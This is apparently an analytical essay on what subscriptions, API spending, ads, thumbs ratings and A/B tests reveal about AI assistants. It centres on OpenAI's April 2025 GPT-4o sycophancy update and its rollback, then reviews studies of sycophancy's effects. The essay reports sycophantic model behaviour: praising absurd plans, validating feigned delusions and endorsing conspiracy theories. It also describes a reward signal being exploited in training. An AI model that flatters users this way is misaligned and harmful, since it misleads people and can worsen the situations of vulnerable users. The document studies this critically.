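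QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but TechRounder notes that this number includes signatures and social media shares as well as cancellations. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, says that most participants were free users, though many people did cancel Plus or Pro. OpenAI appears not to have published the number of cancellations.

It is also unclear how long the boycotters stayed away, because Lee's data end on 3 March. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in March, but that the app passed one billion monthly users in May. New users could have made up for the departures even if none of the boycotters returned.

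Claude's gains lasted longer. The number of people paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, and kept growing after the March spike, according to card data from Indagari, which analyses payments by about 28 million US consumers. The dispute explains only part of this growth. The steepest rise ran from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), which means much of it came before OpenAI's deal. EMARKETER also credits new products and a marketing campaign.

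The people who left in those few days were mostly judging the company. They had learned about a contract, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT's answers had suddenly changed. A developer would be wrong to treat their one-star reviews as ratings of the assistant's behaviour, and Anthropic would be wrong to assume that all its new subscribers preferred Claude's manner. The GPT-4o protesters, by contrast, were complaining about the assistant itself. A developer would have to read users' posts to tell the two groups apart, because a chart of cancellations doesn't show why people left.

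### When businesses or advertisers pay

Businesses often buy access to a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and pay by the amount of text processed. Unlike a subscriber who pays a flat fee, such a business has to consider whether each additional use is worth the money.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with about 950 the year before. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even counting those who spent less or left.

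Revenue retention can be high even when many customers cancel. If ten customers spend $10 each, then five leave and the other five increase their spending to $180 each, total revenue rises from $100 to $900. Revenue retention is 900%, although half the customers have left.

Business spending may respond to quality fairly quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which the commentator Zvi considers slow for the company in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He attributes this mainly to models that users liked less than a competitor's, but also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. A company that buys code can run it to see whether it works, so its next purchase may partly reflect how well the code worked. Companies can also drop one way of paying and keep another. Data from the payments firm Ramp, cited in The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New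 Leaders*, showed more businesses cancelling chatbot subscriptions while API spending kept rising.

Often a business pays for an assistant that other people use. A bank that puts one on its website may want customers to get correct answers, or it may want fewer phone calls. The bank's payments reflect what customers want only to the extent that the bank wants the same thing. If the developer charges by the amount of text, it also earns more from a long answer than from a short one, and more when a task takes three attempts instead of one, until the business notices and looks for another assistant.

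Free users bring in some revenue through advertising. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that they had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue by December. Spread evenly over the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, that would be about $2.70 per person a year, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. The real amounts vary, because OpenAI has not yet shown ads to everyone and some Go subscribers see them too.

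| Who pays | What they pay for | What another conversation does to the developer's income |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | A month's access | Nothing, though it costs money to provide |
| Business using the API | Text processed | Increases it |
| Advertiser | Users' attention | Increases it if the user sees or clicks an advertisement |

A developer that charges a flat fee has some reason to answer a question well and let the user go. If the assistant carries advertising, the developer earns more when the user stays longer. A user who needs four visits to the assistant instead of one to fix a washing machine gives the developer four opportunities to show an advertisement.

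### The five questions

Subscription and cancellation data cover only the minority of users who pay or have paid. Subscribers pay every month, and those who switch assistants also give up a familiar product and perhaps a long history with it. But once a subscription renews automatically, people can keep paying with little thought.

A renewal usually follows weeks of use, so the subscriber may know how some of the assistant's advice turned out. As with a return visit, a bad result affects the decision to renew only if the subscriber connects it with the advice.

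A subscriber pays for the assistant's frankness together with its abilities, usage limits and stored memories, and may cancel solely over the company's politics. A business that pays by usage reveals more about how much of the service it wants, but not which of the model's habits it is paying for.

An assistant can influence whether people keep paying by being useful and by becoming hard to replace. Someone who regards it as a friend may renew only for companionship, whether or not its advice has helped them.

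## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what each signal said

Cancellations usually come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI relied on evidence it could get sooner, from its own tests and from users' ratings, choices and return visits. Nearly all of this evidence favoured the update, but OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

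### From release to rollback

Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tested them with some of its users. The clear winner became known inside the company as HH.

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished on 25 April, when Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit post about a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

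By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to drop HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this could soften the behaviour without retraining. On Monday it began restoring a version from late March, known internally as GG. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

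### What had changed in training

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its longer post, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say what the primary signal measured.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they could still favour flattery. For example, if a frank reply originally outscored a flattering one by 10 points, and three changes each shifted the balance 4 points towards flattery, any one of them would leave the frank reply 6 points ahead. All three together would put the flattering reply 2 points ahead, and training would then push the model towards flattery.

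OpenAI called this an early assessment. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams examined HH's ingredients and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

It is unclear how new this use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs data for the first time, since it had collected the data for years. But OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps earlier versions used the ratings less directly.

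### What OpenAI knew before release

The table shows the evidence from before the release alongside the complaints from the two days after it. Offline tests are those OpenAI runs on a model without involving users.

| Evidence | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, including those of behaviour | OpenAI |
| A/B test: overall | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | OpenAI |
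| A/B test: preference between responses | Users preferred HH's | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| A/B test: return visits | Users were more likely to come back daily | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | OpenAI |
| Public complaint, after release | Absurd flattery and unearned praise | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

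The accounts stress different signals. OpenAI's posts mostly discuss thumbs ratings, and in the first the company blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". The results on preference and daily return come from four employees who spoke to the New York Times. Schechner and colleagues, in the Wall Street Journal, emphasise side-by-side choices as a training signal for GPT-4o. These accounts may all be true, but the difference matters for anyone who wants to avoid a repeat. A developer could have relied on return visits instead if HH had done better only on thumbs ratings, but not if it also did better on return visits.

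None of these accounts gives the size of the effects, the number of participants or the length of the test. "Users preferred HH" could mean they chose it 52% of the time or 70%. With 100,000 choices, even 52% would be far more than chance could explain, although users would have chosen the alternative 48% of the time.

Accounts of what the expert testers found also differ somewhat. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. But managers would then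 have overridden a fairly specific warning, whereas OpenAI's post suggests the warning was vague.

### Why OpenAI followed the numbers

OpenAI says it had to choose between positive test results and a few experts' subjective doubts, and that it launched because test users had responded well. Launching was the easier choice under its rules, because excessive flattery was not formally a reason to stop. A failed safety test could block a launch, but those tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. The company also expected the update to be fairly subtle.

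Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, thinks the decision came naturally to people in his field. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he estimates that a release like this involves perhaps hundreds of measurements. Researchers spend their careers improving scores, and with so many to look at, they can easily forget that the measurements leave out something important.

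The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because an update that flatters users might pass as easily as one that helps them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 candidate updates flatter users too much, and that 90% of these pass the test, compared with 60% of the others. Then 18 flattering updates and 48 others pass. Flattering updates make up 27% of those that pass, up from 20% of all candidates, so passing would be slight evidence that an update flatters too much.

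Now suppose that expert testers sense a problem in 70% of the flattering updates and 20% of the sound ones. Among the updates that passed, they would object to about 13 flattering ones and 10 sound ones. So about 57% of the updates that did well with users but bothered the experts would be too flattering. Under these assumptions, the experts' unease deserves more attention than the users' approval, even though nobody can quantify that unease before launch.

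A test for sycophancy could have settled the disagreement. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was developing its own but had not made it part of the release process. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act, already included a rule against sycophancy.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described GG as more balanced than HH. But in a post on Sunday 27 April, before the rollback began, Altman called "the last couple of" updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that they had some very good parts, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

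Users had complained about the problem for weeks before Altman's post, according to Al-Sibai in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable*. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted with the assistant, so their ratings would hardly have revealed a problem.

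Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. The same question applies to GG. A test that only compared HH with the previous version would have used an already flattering model as its standard.

People disagree on what the episode shows about user signals in general. Four explanations each fit at least part of the evidence, and more than one could be true.

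### Users approved of flattery, and the signals misled OpenAI

The most common explanation is that people enjoyed being flattered, their clicks and choices showed it, and OpenAI mistook this for a sign that the assistant was serving them better. OpenAI largely accepts this explanation, saying that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that it didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

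Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) cites Zvi's charge that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". Lambert doubts this because people who train model behaviour at several companies had told him they didn't think about retention. He thinks the update was an ordinary training and evaluation error. His sources may be right about their own work, but the product team that Turley led did care about return visits. The signals could also have misled OpenAI without anyone wanting to make users dependent.

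A more serious difficulty is that people do not always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or whether to share it with a stranger. Before some choices, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one told to be more sycophantic. Both tended to support what the participant was already inclined to do, but the sycophantic one did so much more strongly. Participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

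If OpenAI's users felt the same way, HH may have won its A/B test because they liked its other changes, despite the flattery. It had fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI had also been trying to improve its science and coding.

The experiment doesn't rule out the more common explanation, though. Its participants made decisions assigned to them, whereas a ChatGPT user may be asking about a marriage or a novel. The extra flattery also came from a written instruction, which could easily be clumsy, while training on millions of users' reactions can find the kinds of flattery people like. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so people may want some flattery but not more than they get now.

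OpenAI could test the explanation with data it probably has, by taking prompts where the user was wrong, sorting HH's replies into frank and flattering ones, and comparing their thumbs ratings and win rates. If the flattering replies did better, users' approval was misleading. If they did worse, HH must have won for other reasons, and OpenAI would need to revise its account of what went wrong.

### The signals were sound but had the wrong weights

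On another view, thumbs ratings are useful, but OpenAI gave them too much weight. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says its earlier mix of rewards had kept sycophancy in check. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this reward model was too easy to exploit. He argues that when training combines several rewards, the model being trained improves on whichever is easiest to raise.

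The argument for using thumbs-down clicks doesn't apply to thumbs-up clicks. Lambert notes that people usually click thumbs-down out of frustration with a definite fault, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A developer could use only the thumbs-down clicks, but users might click thumbs-down on an unwelcome correction, and the model would then learn to avoid correcting people.

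Meta's experiment with hearts gives this view some support, because a smaller weight on hearts did less damage to helpfulness. But even the smaller weight nearly tripled the number of goodbyes, so lowering a signal's weight doesn't remove its bias.

GG, the March version, is harder to explain this way. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have made GG sycophantic. Other user signals might have, including the side-by-side choices OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. In that case, the problem goes beyond how heavily OpenAI weighted one new reward.

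A mistake in the training weights doesn't explain the release either. Training was over by the time of the A/B test, and users' reactions still favored HH. OpenAI surely also gave those reactions too much weight in its decision, but more user ratings of the same kind can't show what the correct weight is. For that, OpenAI would need a separate measure of sycophancy, and it didn't have one in its release process.

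To find out whether the thumbs reward was usable, OpenAI could retrain HH several times, once without the reward and then with different weights on it, and test each version for sycophancy, coding and science. If one of the weights kept the benefits of the ratings without the flattery, the reward was usable. If flattery rose with every increase in users' approval, no weight would have been quite right. OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH after the rollback, but neither post gives results from such a test.

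### The market corrected the mistake

A defender of markets might be fairly pleased with the episode. OpenAI released the update, customers objected, and the company withdrew it within days without a regulator ordering it to. That fits Hayek's idea of competition as discovery. OpenAI also wrote in its longer post that real-world use helps it notice problems its tests miss.

The correction was impressively fast, but it came through what Hirschman calls voice rather than through anything like a price. Users explained in public what was wrong, with examples, and OpenAI read what they wrote. None of the accounts mentions a wave of cancellations. If HH continued to bring people back more often, as it had in the A/B test, usage figures would have given OpenAI a reason to keep it.

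Turley said something similar about the protest that followed GPT-4o's removal in August 2025. He told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that usage and growth looked good while many people were angry, and that the data might not show how the most committed users felt. He added that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" are usually a way to ruin a product. He was talking about a different model, but OpenAI evidently learned of both problems from complaints.

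The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI withdrew HH within a few days of public complaints, but it had kept GG despite weeks of complaints, and a version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in 2025 of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't say which version each person was using, and the conversations may not have caused the crises. Still, these people could not count on the kind of public ridicule that led OpenAI to withdraw HH.

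HH was easy to ridicule because its praise was obviously undeserved. According to VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said the problem was "GPT-4o being really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skilfully might provoke no complaints, because customers can't object to flattery they don't notice.

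Figures on usage and cancellations from 25 to 28 April would show whether customers were leaving. OpenAI's internal messages from that Sunday might be more revealing. They could show whether managers withdrew HH because they feared losing customers, which would be at least an indirect response to the market, or because it broke the company's own rule against sycophancy, in which case they might have withdrawn it even if it had been profitable.

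### The complainers were a vocal minority

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and only a tiny fraction can have posted complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was OpenAI's "most vocal users" who hated HH. People also tend to share the most ridiculous replies, often to questions they invented to trap the model. An A/B test at least samples people who are using ChatGPT as they normally would.

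Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said in a question session on Reddit that some users appreciated the new personality's outgoing, emoji-rich style, particularly for brainstorming and design. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies, while others were exasperated by compliments before every answer. These Reddit users chose to post on one forum, so their posts show that both groups existed but not how large either was.

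Lambert asks whether HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, OpenAI withdrew an improvement from everyone who wanted help with tasks such as spreadsheets. OpenAI has published nothing that rules this out.

But even if most users preferred HH, OpenAI may have been right to withdraw it. Suppose 55% of people like an update better, but it gives dangerous encouragement to one person in 1,000. Among 500 million users, that is half a million people. An A/B test with 100,000 participants would include about 100 such people. Many of them would probably be pleased with the encouragement, and even if they complained, they would barely affect the average.

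The test users and the people who complained may also have been the same sort of people with different information. A test user who reads that her question shows rare insight can take this as a judgement of her question. After the release, she could see online that other users were getting much the same praise about soggy cereal, and the compliment lost its value. In that case, the people who complained were better informed than the test users, although there were fewer of them.

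Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is also evidence that dislike of flattery isn't limited to a few enthusiasts. Its participants had not volunteered a complaint, and on average they rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower. It was also less useful to them. The ordinary chatbot moved people's final choices away from their first inclinations and made their answers to factual problems more accurate, probably because it mentioned things they had overlooked. The more sycophantic chatbot left their first inclinations almost unchanged.

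The most useful evidence would be the thumbs ratings from the days after the release, when hundreds of millions of people had HH. If they stayed as good as in the A/B test, the complainers were probably a minority. If they fell, either the test sample was misleading or people had changed their minds once they knew what to look for. OpenAI could tell which by comparing users who had been in the A/B test with those who first used HH that weekend. It could also break down the ratings by topic to see whether people who liked HH's help with code also liked its advice about their lives.

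## Whether people later endorse what they approved at the time

OpenAI has not published the ratings that would show whether HH's users changed their minds about it. Other researchers have studied the question in experiments, giving people flattering advice and measuring how much they like it and how it affects them.

### Taking people's side in their quarrels

On one Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, and asked 11 AI models for a verdict. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

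The researchers then tested how such support affects people, and registered their plans in advance. In one experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people whom the AI supported with people whom it criticised.

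| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Readiness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to make things better or changing one's behaviour. In the live chat, the AI's support raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. The people with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported.

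Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported these two experiments, with 1,604 people in all, in a preprint of the same name. The published version adds a third, in which 801 people read the same kind of reply and were told it came from either an AI or a person. They gave higher ratings when told it came from a person, but supportive replies shifted their judgement of the quarrel about equally either way.

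These results seem to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot less, but the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an exaggeratedly flattering chatbot with an ordinary one, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one. People could easily prefer support to criticism and still find gushing tiresome. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so part of the 9% may reflect dislike of criticism.

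It is also unclear how many participants the AI misled. The forum's verdict is a rough standard for judging who was right in the imagined quarrels. For the real quarrels, the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous cases and nobody heard the other side, so some of the people who became more certain they were right may have been right.

Everyone answered immediately after reading or chatting. Nobody asked them months later whether they had apologised, or whether they wished the AI had been franker. At the end of the live experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement of their conduct. A second quality rating at that point would have shown how much of the approval depended on thinking the verdict was sincere, but Cheng and colleagues report none. Many participants probably did think it was sincere, since they called the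 supportive AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

These experiments don't record users' later judgments, but real conversations occasionally do, because some users come back and describe what happened. Researchers from Anthropic and academic institutions looked for such cases among 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, and published their findings in January 2026 in *Who's in Charge?*

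The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 graded this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. In a check, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

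Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 760 conversations per million. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

To measure users' approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share in all rated ones. They also examined conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

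| What the conversation may distort | Example of a severe case | Thumbs-up share, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share, signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral verdicts | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Above average | Well below average |

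Some of the cases in the bottom row concern messages to partners, former partners and relatives. Claude had drafted the message or helped the user write it, and the user sent it and then came back upset. Some users wrote that they had regretted it immediately, or that the words hadn't really been theirs. Others reported that the recipient had blocked them or that the quarrel had got worse.

The data don't quite establish that users approve of such help until they see the consequences. The researchers counted regret as a sign that an action had gone against the user's values. They therefore selected this group partly for being unhappy, so its thumbs-down ratings aren't surprising. The comparison also doesn't follow the same people from approval to regret. It does show that a thumbs rating can reflect a later judgment when the user returns to the conversation. People who want help with the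 next message have reason to return, but most people who regret a message probably never tell the assistant.

The row on beliefs gives less reason to hope that time will correct the ratings. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories and expressed no regret. They might still give a thumbs-up if a developer asked them for a rating after these consequences.

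Above-average approval could have innocent causes too. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. According to the paper, some people may also want to defer to someone else, which isn't always a mistake, as when patients defer to doctors.

How much this approval affects training depends on how the developer uses it. *Who's in Charge?* used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Users seemed to prefer such answers, while the reward model neither favored nor penalized them much.

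### What changes over several weeks

A few experiments have followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version used a second step to remove any approval from the model's first draft, which gave the study the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

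People continued to like the sycophantic AI. Throughout the three weeks, they found it more helpful than the other participants found their AIs, felt better after talking to it, and were more willing to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

The negative effects were small and appeared on only some measures. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them and were no less intellectually humble. The three AIs also had similar effects on emotional well-being. In an additional experiment, people blamed the other party in a conflict no more after one conversation with the sycophantic AI than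 after one with the neutral AI. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from their critical AI making people more contrite, although the two teams measured somewhat different things.

On this evidence, users can still approve of sycophancy after three weeks of use. But they were rating each new conversation. To learn whether they endorsed the old ones, the researchers would have had to show them the first week's advice again and ask what they now thought of it.

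The appeal of warmth, by contrast, did fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, for instance by joking, simulating emotion or claiming personal experiences. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points.

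A developer who compared the versions on the first day would have greatly overestimated how much people would enjoy the warmer ones a month later. Helpfulness ratings would not have misled the developer, because they hardly differed between the versions and stayed stable. So whether early and later approval differ depends partly on which question the developer asks.

Users of the warm versions grew more attached to them even as the versions became less engaging. They were sadder when conversations ended than users of the colder versions, and their sadness rose faster over the month, mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. If the same thing happens outside the experiment, return visits could hold steady or rise while people enjoy the assistant less. The researchers found no benefit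 to psychological or social health after four weeks.

In another British trial, reported in Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), participants had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% said they had followed its advice. So did about 60% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people interpret "following advice" generously. The two groups' well-being didn't differ at that point. It is reassuring that ordinary advice from GPT-4o did no lasting harm on average, but most people acted on advice that made them no happier than a chat about hobbies would have. They may still have been glad of it, since people can value sound advice about a difficult job without feeling better three weeks later.

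Studies over longer periods lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later, and the researchers had to correct statistically for those who didn't. Sustained companionship with AI was associated with less human contact and lower well-being. Because the study only observed people's habits, loneliness may have led to the companionship as well as resulted from it. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. They may have decided on reflection that chatbots weren't worth using, or their lives may have changed.

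People can also be critical of what an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Such caution helps when the weakness is visible in the reply, but the man whose letter left out his driving licence saw nothing in the reply to make him suspicious.

### Three standards that can disagree

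These studies use different tests of whether approval was sound. The Claude study tests for regret, which is a later verdict. A second test is the informed verdict, which is what the user would say after learning the relevant facts, whether or not time has passed. A third is the rule the user would choose for such situations before knowing what the assistant would have to tell them. The idea of a considered want combines the first two tests, on the assumption that they agree.

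Suppose a woman shows an assistant her slides the night before a talk. One chart has a wrong number. The assistant notices the error but tells her the slides are excellent.

| Standard | What happens | Her verdict on the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Later verdict | The talk goes smoothly and nobody mentions the chart | Glad of it |
| Informed verdict | A colleague tells her that a client noticed the error and lost confidence | Wishes it had told her |
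| Rule chosen in advance | A month earlier she had asked for encouragement only on the night before a talk | It did as she asked |

If the details were different, the rule could conflict with both of her later judgments. If she had asked to hear about every fault, and the only fault was in a printed handout that she could no longer change, she might be glad the next day that the assistant had let her sleep, and still be glad after learning the facts.

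A user's later verdict is the easiest to collect, but it depends on luck and on what the user happens to find out. The users who continued to believe in conspiracies would still approve of their conversations. Someone who takes sensible advice to change jobs may regret it if the new employer goes bankrupt.

Asking people for their verdict once they know the relevant facts avoids some of this, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant. The woman might judge the praise differently if she also learned that she would have lain awake until four. A developer that chooses the facts can influence the verdict, and so can an assistant that presents them. Cheng and colleagues told participants that an AI's support was assigned, which is a limited version of this test that leaves less room for such choices.

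Users who choose a rule in advance have the advantage of deciding without a compliment on the screen. Some evidence suggests that people's general views differ from their choices in the moment. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked how important various kinds of support were, people valued emotional support and validation much more from those close to them than from an AI, but valued information equally from both. Yet when 500 other people held short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, typically saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose it were no more likely than the rest to say that it gave the most useful advice.

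This doesn't prove that they broke a rule of their own. They could value validation more from friends and still want some from an AI, and nobody asked them to set a rule. People who set rules also can't foresee every case. Someone who demands complete frankness may later have good reason to want less of it, such as in the week of a funeral.

### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

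All three standards rely on the user's own wants. In the mid-twentieth century, economists argued about what follows if the producer has helped to create those wants.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a rich country need not keep producing more just because its people want more, since wants that production creates can't show that the production is urgent. As a society grows richer, he wrote, wants increasingly arise from the process that satisfies them. People learn to want what their neighbours have, and firms create further wants by advertising. He called this the dependence effect. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. We might admire his efforts to get the shirts if the demons came on their own. But if he had raised them himself, and each shirt roused them to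 greater efforts, we could fairly ask whether he should deal with the demons instead.

Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people mostly learn what to want from seeing what others enjoy, but he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had ever written any, and Hayek thought it absurd to conclude that literature has little value. If only unlearned wants counted, he argued, almost all of civilisation would be worthless.

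He also argued that although firms try to shape tastes, each competes with many others and with everything else in a person's surroundings. A single firm can therefore influence what consumers want but not determine it, and consumers still choose between the offers.

Hayek was surely right that where a want comes from doesn't settle whether it is worth having. A user who has learned from an assistant to enjoy having her arguments taken apart has acquired that taste from a producer, and may be much better off for it. His point about influence is less general, because it holds only while competitors can still reach the consumer. And even if the passion for shirts that Galbraith's demons instil in a man deserves respect, his purchases are poor evidence that the demons serve him well, and the example of the novel doesn't change that.

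### Sugden's defence of choice

A developer might respond that it should not judge its users' wants, wherever they came from. The economist Robert Sugden has defended this position more carefully than anyone else, chiefly in *The Community of Advantage* (2018).

Economists usually measure how well off people are by how far they satisfy their preferences. This requires coherent preferences, but experiments keep finding that people's preferences aren't coherent. For example, the same cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed first. Sugden argues that people have an interest in opportunity, in being able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. He therefore doesn't ask which choice reveals what the customer really prefers. In his view, a person can regard her past and future choices as her own without having to show that they are consistent.

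Many behavioural economists instead treat incoherent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would choose without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person has an inner rational self with stable preferences, and that faulty psychology distorts its wishes. Nobody has shown that such a self exists. A customer with perfect information, attention and self-control may still find cake more appealing when it is at the front of the display, without being mistaken about any fact.

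This criticism applies to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, which counts the reflective self's values but not the impulsive self's. It also applies to the idea of a considered want, which suggests that facts and time would lead a user to one answer. She may want comfort when she reflects in the evening and criticism when she reflects in the morning. A developer who claims to know which she really wants is probably guessing, and may favour the answer that fits its own idea of a sensible person.

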